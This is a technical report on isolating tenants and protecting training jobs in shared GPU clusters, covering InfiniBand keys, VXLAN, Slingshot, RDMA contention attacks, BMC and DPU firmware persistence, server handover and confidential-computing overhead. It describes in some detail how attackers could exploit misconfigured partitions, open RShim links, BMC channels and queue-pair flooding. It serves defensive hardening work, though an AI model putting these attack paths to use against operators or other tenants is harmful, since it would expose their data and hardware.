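On one cluster, the provider had created a private partition, 0x2601, with the full-membership key 0xa601. But it had left the default partition's full-membership key, 0xffff, active, so any two servers with that key could communicate, whatever private partitions they belonged to. A query to the network's directory returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed the names of other customers and the provider's internal partitions.

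The testers stopped there, so they did not show that they could read another tenant's data. An attacker would still have needed a valid R_Key and a program that accepted the connection. The testers told the provider to delete the default key and change the key that protects the directory.

On the other cluster, the testers' servers were full members of both a private partition, 0x7001, and the default one. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network but could not exchange test messages between their own four servers. Nanos and colleagues blame the partition settings for both problems. However, full members of the same partition should be able to communicate, so something else was probably wrong as well.

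This cluster also had no management key, which may explain part of the exposure. Partition checks do not apply to the packets that the subnet manager uses to discover and configure devices, and common mapping tools use the same kind of packet. Correcting the partitions alone might therefore have left the network's layout visible.

### Keys for managing the network

A server that could impersonate the subnet manager could add itself to any partition. The management key, or M_Key, prevents this because a protected card or switch ignores configuration changes that do not include the right key. NVIDIA's security guide describes several levels of protection. At level 0, anyone can read a device's settings, including its M_Key. Level 1 hides the key but leaves the other settings readable. At level 2, the device rejects read requests that do not include the key.

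NVIDIA recommends level 2, a separate key for each port, and new keys every day. Separate keys limit the damage if an attacker learns one of them.

M_Keys have a weakness when the subnet manager fails. If a device reports a wrong key and gets no answer from the manager within a set time (NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds), it drops its protection so that a replacement manager can take over. An attacker could therefore try to overload the manager and then take its place.

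Oracle reduces this risk by limiting how many management requests each server can send. It also turns on a firewall in each card's firmware that stops the tenant's server from sending subnet management packets at all. Oracle locks this setting before handing over the server, so a tenant with root cannot turn it off.

The subnet administration key, or SA_Key, protects the directory that servers use to find routes and services. Adding or deleting a record requires this key, so an ordinary tenant cannot redirect others to a false service. Oracle also requires it for sensitive lookups, such as requests for hardware identifiers.

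The manager assigns a card to a partition by its 64-bit identifier, but Oracle found that a tenant with root can change this identifier. If two cards have the same identifier, the manager may disable both, so an attacker could disconnect another customer by copying the identifier of that customer's card. To prevent this, Oracle records each card's identifier at the factory and gives the manager a list of which card belongs at each switch port. The manager then shuts down only the port with the wrong card.

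NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse these features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. It now offers preset security profiles and a tool that checks the settings. The choice of profile matters because "Bare Metal Cloud" sets up partitions, while "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds the full set of management keys and rate limits. NVIDIA also describes tenants on InfiniBand as "cryptographically" separated, which is misleading because the keys are access tokens and play no part in encryption, as its own security guide explains.

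### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Many training clusters use Ethernet with a form of RDMA called RoCE. The older way to divide an Ethernet network is the VLAN, which allows only 4,096 IDs. Virtual Extensible LAN (VXLAN) allows about 16 million, as explained in *ScaleAcross*, a study of training across several data centres (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026).

VXLAN puts each of a tenant's packets inside another packet labelled with the number of the tenant's virtual network. The physical network, called the underlay, carries the outer packet to its destination. The device there extracts the original packet and delivers it only within the same virtual network. A companion system, EVPN, gives the devices the locations of each tenant's machines.

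The tenant must not control the device that adds the label. On bare metal, this means using the switch or a DPU that the tenant cannot reconfigure. Hardware is also faster. Friese and colleagues note that virtual networks built from software devices on the server are usually too slow for supercomputing. The extra headers add about 50 bytes to each packet, or 1.2% of the data in a packet carrying 4,096 bytes.

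Oracle also requires a new server to authenticate through the 802.1X standard before it can access the back-end RoCE network. The switch port then joins the network of the cluster Oracle has assigned the server to. InfiniBand has no equivalent step, because the subnet manager has to communicate with a card over the network before configuring it.

### Giving each container a network identity

These methods work well when a tenant has a whole server. If containers from several tenants share a server and its network card, their traffic reaches the switch through one port, and the switch cannot identify which container sent a packet unless the card reliably labels each packet.

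HPE's Slingshot network, which Isambard-AI uses, labels packets with a virtual network identifier (VNI). When administrators turn on enforcement, a switch delivers a packet only if both the sending and receiving network cards have permission to use its VNI. Each card's driver controls which programs on a server can use each VNI. It checks a program's Linux user or group ID only when the program opens an endpoint.

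This check fails for containers because a tenant may be root inside one and can then take on any user ID there. Making the driver look up the real user ID on the host does not help, because Kubernetes normally runs all its containers under the same host user.

Friese and colleagues changed the driver to check the container's network namespace instead. The kernel gives each namespace a number that programs inside the container cannot change. When Kubernetes creates a container, a plug-in reads this number, gets a VNI for the job and tells the driver to allow only that combination. When the job ends, the system waits 30 seconds before reusing the VNI, and forces any remaining containers to stop within that time. Otherwise, a new tenant could receive a VNI that an old container was still using.

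In tests on two servers, throughput and latency with the design stayed within 1% of the results without it, which is about the normal variation between runs. Typical job start-up delays rose by 3.5% when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6% when 500 arrived at once.

Watson and colleagues reproduced the design on Isambard-AI and tried to attack it. They gave a third container the VNI and service number of two others that were communicating. The third container still could not open an endpoint, because it was in the wrong namespace. The result is encouraging, but they call the test preliminary, and it covered only one kind of attack.

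Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds in Kubernetes, with or without the added isolation, compared with 2.22 microseconds outside Kubernetes. The namespace check therefore added no measurable delay, but Kubernetes itself added 40%. Large messages still transferred at the network's full 200 gigabits per second. Training jobs that exchange large blocks of data should therefore slow down only a little, though jobs that wait for many small messages could slow down more.

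With this design, each card can support only three isolated containers at a time. Jobs that need Slingshot have to load libraries from the host, so they run in a part of Kubernetes that permits privileged containers. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the isolation. A tenant who could start a privileged container might take over the host and change the driver's rules.

| Network | Tenant label | What enforces it | Mistake to look for |
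|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand | 15-bit partition number and a membership bit | Network card and switch | Full membership of the default partition, or no M_Key |
| Ethernet with VXLAN | Virtual network number, about 16 million available | Switch or DPU | Tenants able to reach the underlay |
| Slingshot | VNI | Driver, network card and switch | Switch enforcement off, or user numbers checked inside containers |

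### Overloading a shared network card

Separating tenants' traffic does not guarantee each tenant a fair share of the network, as *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) points out in a survey of the links between accelerators. Kim and colleagues tested how much one container could harm others that shared its network card. They used two servers with NVIDIA BlueField-3 cards and gave each container its own virtual function, a part of the card that looks like a separate device.

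Virtual functions still share the card's small internal memory and its processing units. Each RDMA connection uses a queue pair, one queue for sending and one for receiving, and the card keeps information about active queue pairs in its internal memory. If one tenant creates too many queue pairs, the card has to keep fetching information about other tenants' queue pairs from the server's main memory.

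When the attacker flooded the card with queue pairs, a victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second, a loss of about 94%. The attacker used less than 5 gigabits per second, so a provider watching only for heavy traffic could miss the attack. In a test with three victims, each lost more than 90% of its bandwidth.

Another attack repeatedly accessed new memory addresses, which filled the card's store of address translations. After 40 seconds, the victim's average latency had risen from 1.56 to 1,746 microseconds. One affected card could delay every server in a training job.

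Kim and colleagues capped the attacker at 4 gigabits per second and gave it low priority, but two other containers still performed 73.4% worse than normal. They propose a system called HT-Verbs that would measure each container's use of the card and slow down abusive ones, but they have not built it.

### The MTRDMA defence

*MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that limits how many queue pairs and registered memory regions each tenant can create. It intercepts a program's requests to the standard RDMA library and rejects any that would exceed the tenant's quota. It does not handle the data that programs send afterwards, and it works with existing network cards, kernels and applications.

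The test used 100-gigabit ConnectX-6 cards. The victim started at about 91.5 gigabits per second. A neighbour then opened 100 queue pairs and sent small messages through them.

| Protection | Victim's bandwidth during the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 Gb/s | 94.5% |
| PeRF, which schedules traffic | 10.63 Gb/s | 88.4% |
| Justitia, which schedules traffic | 11.45 Gb/s | 87.3% |
| MTRDMA | 91.45 Gb/s | 0.08% |

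PeRF and Justitia divide bandwidth between existing connections, but they act only after a neighbouring tenant's extra queue pairs have filled the card's memory. MTRDMA stops the neighbour from creating those extra queue pairs. It added about 36 microseconds to the 240 needed to create a queue pair, a negligible delay for a connection that may last for days. Without an attack, bandwidth stayed within 1% of normal.

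MTRDMA runs inside the tenant's own programs, so a malicious tenant can bypass it. Wang and colleagues call it a way to contain resource use, not a security boundary. They back it up with a Linux limit on the total number of RDMA objects a tenant can create. With a limit of 20, a tenant who bypassed MTRDMA could create nine queue pairs instead of 100.

But the Linux limit is too strict for some legitimate programs. It counts memory regions together with queue pairs, and one database in the tests needed 1,000 memory regions. Raising the limit enough for the database would also let a tenant who bypassed MTRDMA create 100 queue pairs and repeat the attack. The operator could then detect this and stop the tenant, because MTRDMA compares its records with the kernel's about once a second.

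The quotas could also restrict training. The ConnectX-6 card's performance starts to degrade somewhere between 50 and 100 queue pairs per port. If each of 128 training processes connected directly to all the others, each would need at least 127 queue pairs. MTRDMA therefore suits small jobs on shared servers better than large training runs, which should have dedicated network cards.

Tenants with separate network cards can still interfere with each other, because they may share switches and links. When a card's buffers fill up, it can send pause frames, which signal the device at the other end of the link to stop transmitting. Kim and colleagues produced more than 40,000 pause frames in some tests. Depending on the network's settings, these pauses can spread back through the switches, so operators should monitor them even if no tenants share a server.

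### Encrypting back-end traffic

Partitions and virtual networks do not hide data from someone who controls a switch or taps a cable. MACsec and IPsec are the two established ways to encrypt Ethernet traffic. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes a move from these towards Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard for AI clusters.

MACsec encrypts each link separately, which protects data on the cables, but every switch decrypts the data before sending it on. IPsec can encrypt data from one server's network card to another's, so the switches between them can read only the addresses they need. Ultra Ethernet includes encryption designed for the kind of traffic RDMA carries. For InfiniBand, Friese and colleagues mention a research design called sRDMA, which encrypts data on programmable network cards.

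MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is 0.8% of the data in a packet carrying 4,096 bytes but 12.5% in one carrying 256. Encryption can also add delay, and the hardware that does it has to work at the full speed of the network. If the server's processors had to encrypt the traffic instead, the job would lose much of the benefit of RDMA. The effect on training depends on how much of the communication happens while the GPUs are busy calculating.

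Encryption also conflicts with a feature of some switches, which speed up training by adding together the results from many GPUs and sending back the total to reduce traffic. A switch cannot normally add encrypted numbers. UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, has an optional mode that protects this traffic but allows approved switches to process it. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* explains that the tenant then has to trust those switches as well as the accelerators, but not the software that manages them. A tenant unwilling to trust the switches has to give up the feature.

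Encrypting the back-end network makes the most sense when the tenant distrusts the operator or when traffic leaves the building. If the only concern is other tenants, correctly configured partitions and management keys block the more likely attacks with almost no loss of speed.

### Protecting shared storage

Tenants also have to reach storage, which often serves the whole cluster. Oracle puts storage on the front-end network, away from the back-end traffic between GPUs. A mistake in the back-end partitions therefore does not by itself expose the storage servers, but the front-end network needs its own separation.

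Nanos and colleagues found two kinds of storage mistake. Some storage servers did not properly check which tenant was allowed to use a volume, a separate area of storage that a server can use like a disk. In other cases, tenants could reach the underlay beneath their virtual networks, which might let them contact storage servers that those virtual networks should hide.

Limited membership can help separate tenants on an InfiniBand storage network. If the storage servers are full members of a partition and the tenants' servers are limited members, each tenant can reach the storage but not the other tenants. The storage servers can still communicate with every tenant, so they have to control which tenants can open each volume.

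Access to storage should not depend on anything a tenant can change. Some network file systems accept the user ID that the client computer sends without verifying it, so a tenant with root can send any ID. Slingshot's original check had the same weakness. The provider should give each tenant a separate volume and accept requests for it only from that tenant's virtual network and with that tenant's credentials. An attacker would then have to get past both checks to read another company's checkpoints.

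On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues avoided shared storage for their medical research system by creating encrypted volumes on the servers' own solid-state drives. Local volumes are simpler to isolate, but their capacity grows only as servers are added, and the team left scalable shared storage for later work. This design would be awkward for a large training job, which may need tens of terabytes of data and somewhere to keep checkpoints after its servers move to another tenant.

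A provider can test its storage by creating two tenancies and trying to open the first tenant's volume from the second, first with the second tenant's own credentials and then with a user number copied from the first. It should also try to contact the storage servers' underlay addresses directly. If the storage supports RDMA, the provider has to repeat these tests over RDMA.

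## Firmware left behind on reused bare-metal servers

Separate networks and storage isolate a tenant from the provider's other current customers. However, a previous customer may have modified the server's firmware, which reinstalling the operating system does not replace.

Large training customers often prefer whole servers because they share less with other tenants and avoid the slowdown of a virtual machine. They can also choose their own kernel and drivers and keep the provider's staff out of the operating system.

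Bare-metal providers give each tenant root access to real hardware, so a tenant can often install new firmware on the server's chips, which a hypervisor would normally prevent. Guo and Tomlinson list the places where malicious firmware could hide: the BMC, network cards, GPUs, storage controllers and UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processors and loads the operating system. Malicious code there can survive replacing the disk. Attackers can also put UEFI malware in a small startup partition on the drive. Erasing the drive removes this malware, but not malware in the motherboard's flash chip.

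The more servers a customer rents, the more likely it is to get a bad one. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 10 of a provider's 2,000 servers, and a laboratory then rents 1,000 of the 2,000 at random. The chance that it avoids all 10 is less than one in 1,000. One bad server could compromise a whole training job, because the job's processes usually trust each other.

### The computer on the network card

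NVIDIA's BlueField DPU has an Arm processor and its own BMC. In DPU mode, the Arm processor controls the card. The processor inspects the first packet of each new connection and can then give the card's switching hardware a rule for handling the rest. A provider can use these rules to limit which machines a tenant can reach.

This works only if the tenant cannot manage the card. NVIDIA's current *Modes of Operation* documentation describes the default mode on DPU models as "host-trusted". This mode lets the server's administrator manage the card, and on rented bare metal the administrator is the tenant.

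| Mode | Default on | What a tenant with root can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | SuperNIC models | Manage the card, which works as an ordinary network card and runs none of the provider's software |
| DPU mode | DPU models | Manage the card, including its firmware and mode |
| DPU mode with zero trust | No models | Use the network through the card but not manage it, if the provider has applied every restriction |

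In the default DPU mode, the server has a private link to the card's Arm processor through the RShim driver. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's set-up procedure uses this link to restart the processor and install a complete operating system on it. A tenant could use the same procedure to remove the limits on their own traffic. The new software would stay on the card when the provider reinstalled the server, and could then spy on the next tenant's traffic.

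Nanos and colleagues found the link open on at least one server after checking a handful of providers. They do not report using it, and the sample is too small to show how common the mistake is. They also mention CVE-2025-23299, a flaw in a BlueField management interface that could let a highly privileged local user run code. NVIDIA's public notice does not connect that flaw to RShim.

Another problem with the default, besides RShim, is that root on the server can change the card from DPU mode to NIC mode unless the provider has blocked that option. After the card restarts, the provider's software no longer runs on it, so the network switches must also enforce the separation between tenants.

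Zero-trust mode closes RShim and stops the server from installing firmware on the card or claiming control of its ports. It also blocks access to the card's hardware counters and tracing tools. The server cannot turn this mode on or off; the provider does that from the card's own operating system or BMC. NVIDIA lets providers apply the restrictions individually, so providers have to check each one.

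A provider could also choose the right settings and still hand over a server with the RShim link open. Most of the restrictions take effect immediately, but closing RShim requires a power cycle, according to NVIDIA's manual for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that sets them. A customer can check from the server whether the RShim link is gone and whether the setting that controls the card's mode is read-only, which indicates zero-trust mode.

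NVIDIA does not support zero-trust restrictions in NIC mode, the default for its SuperNIC cards. Providers that use NIC mode have to separate tenants on the switches and protect the card's firmware another way, such as by choosing cards that accept only signed updates.

### What a BMC can do

According to *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Moore, 2026), a single login to a BMC can give access to the server's screen, keyboard, power switch and text console, and the ability to update firmware. A user can also attach a virtual disk and start the server from it. Some BMCs can read and write part of the server's memory without its operating system detecting it, although an IOMMU can block this on some servers.

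Tenants must not be able to reach the network that connects the BMCs. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that an attacker who compromised one BMC could spread to others and keep thousands of servers restarting until staff went to the machines in person. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, but the danger follows from the BMC's ordinary functions.

A separate management network may not isolate a server's BMC, because many BMCs can share the server's ordinary network port instead of using their own, which puts them on the tenant's network. A command to the BMC can switch it between the two ports, so operators should check which one it is using.

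Even when the BMC is closed off from the network, software on the server can send it commands over an internal channel that requires no login. On OpenBMC, an open-source system that many manufacturers build on, these commands have administrator rights by default. A tenant with root can therefore create a BMC account or install new BMC firmware. OpenBMC has an optional filter that accepts only approved commands, and Moore reports that some bare-metal providers disable the channel.

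### The Cloudborne experiment

In February 2019, Eclypsium published research showing that a change to a server's BMC could pass from one cloud customer to the next. It rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service, choosing a data centre with few servers of that type to have a good chance of getting the same one back. The server already had the manufacturer's latest BMC firmware.

The researchers made a harmless but easily recognised change to the BMC's firmware, flipping one bit in a comment, and installed the altered copy. They also created an extra BMC user with administrator rights, then returned the server. After renting several more servers from another account, they identified the original server by its serial number.

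IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra user but not the altered firmware, so someone checking only the list of users would have thought the BMC was clean. The BMC also kept its root password and its logs, which could reveal the previous customer's activity to a new one. Installing the latest firmware gave no protection, because the BMC accepted an altered copy of it.

Eclypsium first told IBM about the problem in September 2018. In February 2019 IBM announced a fix and rated it "low severity", while Eclypsium scored the problem 9.3 out of 10. Tech Monitor reports that Eclypsium still had unauthorised access on 26 February, despite IBM's reported reflashing. IBM's rating is hard to defend for a service that sells dedicated hardware, since any customer could have made the change. However, an attacker could not easily choose the victim, and the experiment did not include a working malicious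 implant.

Eclypsium's main recommendation was that providers extend their cleaning process to firmware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All*. Seven years later, Nanos and colleagues still list recycling machines without automated firmware and operating system installation as a common bad design at GPU clouds, though they do not say how many providers do this.

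### Attacks on BMCs and UEFI

Criminals were already attacking BMCs before Cloudborne. Moore's history includes the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 and iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021 in the BMCs of HPE servers. iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the malware faked the installation and remained in place, so operators cannot rely on a BMC's own report that an update succeeded.

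In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a vulnerability in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software, which many server makers use. The BMC gave special treatment to requests from its own server, but identified them partly by information the sender supplied. An attacker on the network could therefore pose as the server and get full control without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the vulnerability's severity as 10.0, the maximum.

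CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. The notice does not describe the attacks, so it is not known whether any involved AI clusters.

More flaws followed in 2026. Moore runs runZero, which sells tools for finding exposed devices. Using several AI models, Moore examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 findings, 23 of them critical or high severity. Most require a valid login to exploit, but four attack chains on three vendors' systems do not. The tested platforms included NVIDIA's BlueField-3. runZero lists OpenBMC, Dell, HPE, Supermicro and AMI MegaRAC among those affected. In September, todb (2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC in the runZero blog post *Lights Out*. These flaws let attackers bypass OpenBMC's login or gain extra rights.

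Moore also compared devices on the public internet with a sample from inside companies. Counting the new flaws, an attacker could take over 22.9% of the internet devices and 29.2% of the internal ones without credentials. The internal devices were evidently no better protected. On a GPU cloud, a tenant who gets onto the management network would be in a similar position to an intruder inside one of these companies.

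According to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026), the security company Lava found 36,872 BMC interfaces on the internet that used IPMI, an old management protocol. About two-thirds sent a scrambled form of a password to anyone who requested it, which an attacker can try to crack offline. Updates cannot fix this because the IPMI standard requires it. Operators can use long random passwords, but they also need to block access or turn the protocol off.

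*24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026), from a security vendor, reports that researchers found ransom notes on some exposed servers, which suggests attackers had already broken in but does not show how. Neither these reports nor Moore's history describes a real attack in which malicious firmware passed from one cloud customer to the next. Eclypsium's experiment is still the best evidence for that danger.

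*Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) describes CVE-2026-97631, a serious flaw from October 2026 in EDK2, the open-source UEFI code that nearly all major server makers use. The flaw can let an attacker run code while a server starts, but only with certain network boot settings. The attack must also be tailored to the hardware and works only for a few moments. Large clusters often start their servers over a network, so operators should install the update and keep tenants off that network.

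### How measured boot detects changes

Moore found several ways that signature checks, which are meant to reject altered firmware, can fail. One vendor's BMC seemed to use only a checksum, which detects accidental damage, but an attacker can recalculate it for an altered file. Another read the key for checking signatures from a file that an attacker could replace. On one vendor's BMCs, restoring a malicious settings file could also plant code that ran at every start. This left the firmware unchanged, and a reset did not remove the code.

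Operators therefore need evidence of what actually ran. In measured boot, each piece of startup software computes a digest of the next piece before running it. It sends the digest to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next piece)

Here H is the function that computes a digest, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the server loads three pieces with digests d₁, d₂ and d₃. The register holds H(0 ‖ d₁) after the first piece and H(H(0 ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂) after the second. After the third, its value depends on all three digests and their order. Software can add to this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, and only a restart returns it to zero.

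The operator then sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with its register values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the values differ from those of a known clean server with the same hardware, firmware and settings, something has changed. Secure Boot blocks software without a valid signature. Measured boot records what ran, so it can also reveal an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

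The first measurement is hard to trust because altered UEFI firmware that measured itself could report the digest of the original. Measurement therefore has to begin with something a tenant cannot change, such as code fixed in the processor or a separate chip that checks the firmware before the processors start. This is called a hardware root of trust, and Guo and Tomlinson recommend it as a defense against UEFI attacks.

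A server's TPM does not automatically cover its BMC, DPU and GPUs, which each need a root of trust or a separate chip that can check them. Measurements also miss malicious changes made after startup and any settings left out of the measurement process. They cannot show that genuine firmware is free of flaws, so operators still need to reflash the firmware and erase its settings between tenants.

### Handing a server to the next tenant

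A careful handover could go as follows:

1. Remove the server from the scheduler, revoke the old tenant's credentials and mark the server as unclean. The automation should refuse to rent it out until every later step has succeeded.
2. Disconnect it from all tenant networks at the switches. The DPU cannot do this reliably, because the tenant may have changed it. The server should be able to reach only an isolated network for cleaning, with a separate connection for its BMC.
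3. Copy the BMC's logs elsewhere for investigators, then reflash the BMC, UEFI, DPU, network cards, GPUs and drives from the operator's own files. On the DPU, replace both the firmware and the operating system. Erase stored settings too, and disconnect the power completely so that nothing from the old session keeps running.
4. Verify each device by reading back its firmware and comparing the digest with the expected one. A separate chip should do the reading where possible, since malware could lie about its own contents. Check the BMC again after cleaning the other devices, because it exchanges messages with them without authentication and a tampered card could attack it.
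5. Replace the passwords, keys and certificates on the BMC and DPU. Each server needs its own, because IPMI requires the BMC to store passwords in a recoverable form. A tenant who extracted a shared password could use it on other servers.
6. Erase the drives and clear the GPUs' memory.
7. Restart the server and compare its measurements with the known values.
8. Provision it for the next tenant. Turn on the DPU's zero-trust restrictions, cycle the power, and disable or filter the internal channel to the BMC. Then install the operating system and test from inside it that RShim and the management network are out of reach. Only after that should the operator connect the new tenant's networks.

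If a check fails, the operator should keep the server out of service and investigate before overwriting the evidence. The operator also needs a record of who rented each server, so that it can find other servers the same tenant used.

### The cost of idle GPUs

Operators object that a server earns no revenue while its firmware is being reflashed. The server in Eclypsium's experiment took about 45 minutes to set up, even though IBM did not reflash the BMC. A full procedure could take longer, depending on the hardware and how many devices the operator can update at once.

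If cleaning adds an hour and each server has eight GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each, the operator loses $24 per server, or $24,000 for 1,000 servers. After a 90-day rental, that is less than 0.05% of the income. If every rental lasted two hours, like the late Apertus training stage, cleaning would take up a third of the server's time.

The objection is therefore weak for long training runs but reasonable for short jobs. An operator can reserve a group of servers for one tenant and run the full procedure only when the tenant changes. It can also clean returned servers while customers use spare ones, or offer short rentals only in virtual machines, which keep most of the server's firmware out of the tenant's reach. The operator may still need to check the firmware of any GPU passed through to a virtual machine.

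Reflashing can also disable devices when an update fails. If each server has 20 devices to reflash and one update in 10,000 fails, cleaning 1,000 servers would disable about two devices. Operators could reduce this number by checking firmware measurements first and reflashing only the servers that don't match. That is a reasonable compromise when servers move between teams in one company, provided that the measurements cover every device. When servers move between competing customers, reflashing all of them is safer because it also removes changes that the measurements missed.

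Time pressure can undermine even a good procedure, as the missing network key in the SemiAnalysis survey suggests. If the automation blocks a server until it passes every check, staff cannot skip one to meet a deadline. Before they rent, customers can ask for a contract that requires a cleaning record for each server, with dates and firmware digests.

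## Protecting a training job from the cluster's operator with confidential computing

Most of the controls described so far protect tenants from each other. The operator still manages the hypervisor and the hardware, so it can normally read a job's weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and the tenant checks the hardware before sending it secrets. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation.

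### Starting a protected job

Suppose a laboratory wants to fine-tune a secret model on a rented server. It uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on its own key server, outside the operator's control.

The operator first switches the GPUs to confidential mode and resets them. After the reset, each GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The hypervisor then starts a confidential virtual machine, using SEV-SNP on an AMD processor or TDX on an Intel one. The processor measures the guest's initial software, much as in measured boot.

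NVIDIA's driver inside the guest agrees on a secret session key with the GPU. The hypervisor passes their messages along but cannot work out the key from them. The guest then collects signed evidence, called attestation, in two reports. One comes from the processor and describes the virtual machine, and the other comes from the GPU and describes its firmware and settings.

The laboratory's key server checks the signatures, compares the measurements with the expected values, and sends the decryption key only if both reports match. If the operator added a back door to the guest image, the measurement would differ and the weights would stay encrypted. The key server should also reject a GPU in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but exposes performance counters that could leak information about the job.

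The GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the hypervisor can read. The driver encrypts the data before putting it there, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. A tag on each message reveals any change, and both sides count the messages, so a resent copy of an old message fails the check. The hardware destroys the keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

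### What the operator can still see and do

The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, and it usually handles the guest's disks and network. The operator can therefore see when a job runs, how much data it sends to the GPUs, how large its checkpoints are and which addresses it contacts. Regular bursts of traffic could reveal the length of a training step.

A malicious host can learn more by watching how the guest uses memory. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* summarizes research in which a host traced a TDX guest's memory accesses in blocks as small as a cache line, typically 64 bytes. AMD considers such techniques known and outside the threat model of its own SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. Encryption keys are probably at more risk than weights, because the arithmetic on the weights happens in the GPU.

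Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) covers a related timing attack on TDX by a host with full control. Flashbots, which runs services on TDX, concluded that the attack did not directly affect its products because it trusts its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may be sensible, but confidential computing is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

The operator can also stop the job by cutting its power or network. NVIDIA explicitly excludes denial of service from its threat model. An operator that controls storage can delete an encrypted checkpoint or replace it with an older one, which is another reason to keep checkpoint digests outside that storage.

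Confidential computing does not fix flaws inside the guest. If the laboratory's image contains an open Ray job interface, attestation only confirms that the server is running that image, and an attacker who reaches the interface can read the weights after the guest has decrypted them. A malicious Python package or an AI agent that gains root in the guest can also read them. The laboratory still has to harden and patch its image, and give the key server new expected measurements after every update.

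### Measured overhead

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It compares the same work with and without protection on one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published unfavourable ones.

| Work | GPUs | Cost of protection |
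|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | Steps 13% longer |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | Steps 24% longer |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token | 8 | Steps 11% longer |
| Inference with unmodified software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Inference with modified software | 1 | Usually about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
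| Inference with tuned software | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| Inference with tuned software | 8 | About 3% less output, but 14% with short answers |

The paper's summary gives the training overhead as 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 8-bit result. NVIDIA's headline figure, up to 98% of normal speed, is for inference only. A laboratory that planned its training around that figure would be badly short of GPU time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training on a single GPU, where there would be no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

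With confidential computing, arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, but communication between the processor and GPUs is slower. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it, and the delay was longer with eight GPUs. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending them as one. In a test that imitated a language model, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

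Copying data between the processor and a GPU is also much slower, because a single processor core handles the encryption for each GPU. Protected copies ran at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. The slowdown matters little for training that keeps its data on the GPUs. Copying the 150 GB of the largest Apertus model from eight GPUs for a checkpoint would take roughly two to five seconds instead of less than half a second.

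In training, GPUs constantly combine their results over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting this traffic, but something else seems to contribute. In their test of this kind of exchange on four GPUs, throughput fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, so the same exchange would take about 19% longer. Even a job that only communicated would then slow down by 19%, less than the 24% they measured for 8-bit training. Delays in small messages, which took about four times as long, might explain the rest, and so might the slower commands.

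### NVLink and traffic between servers

Multi-GPU support depends on the GPU generation. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can have one GPU or all eight in a server. With all eight, traffic over NVLink is unencrypted, which improves performance, and attestation covers the NVLink switches as well as the GPUs. The hypervisor cannot access these links, but someone who tapped the circuit board might be able to read the traffic.

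Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed the B200 as ready for general use with one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA now supports up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs together. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin platform, but such a listing does not establish that a job can run at full speed across many servers.

Large training runs need to move data between GPUs in different servers, and this is the weakest part of confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Data instead has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. The guest also has to encrypt the data again before sending it, because the operator controls the network.

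They did not measure the resulting slowdown, but their other figures suggest that it could be severe. If each GPU has a 400-gigabit-per-second network card, the card can move 50 gigabytes per second. The encrypted path out of the GPU carries about 10, so the GPU could use only about a fifth of the card's capacity.

A newer standard, TDISP, would let the guest trust a GPU or network card enough to give it direct access to private memory. If the GPU, network card and processor all supported it, direct transfers between servers could work again. Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP with a compatible processor, but Asad and Grunseid found that the support their system needed was not yet shipping in June 2026. Before signing a contract, a laboratory should ask the provider to demonstrate a protected job running across several servers with its actual network cards.

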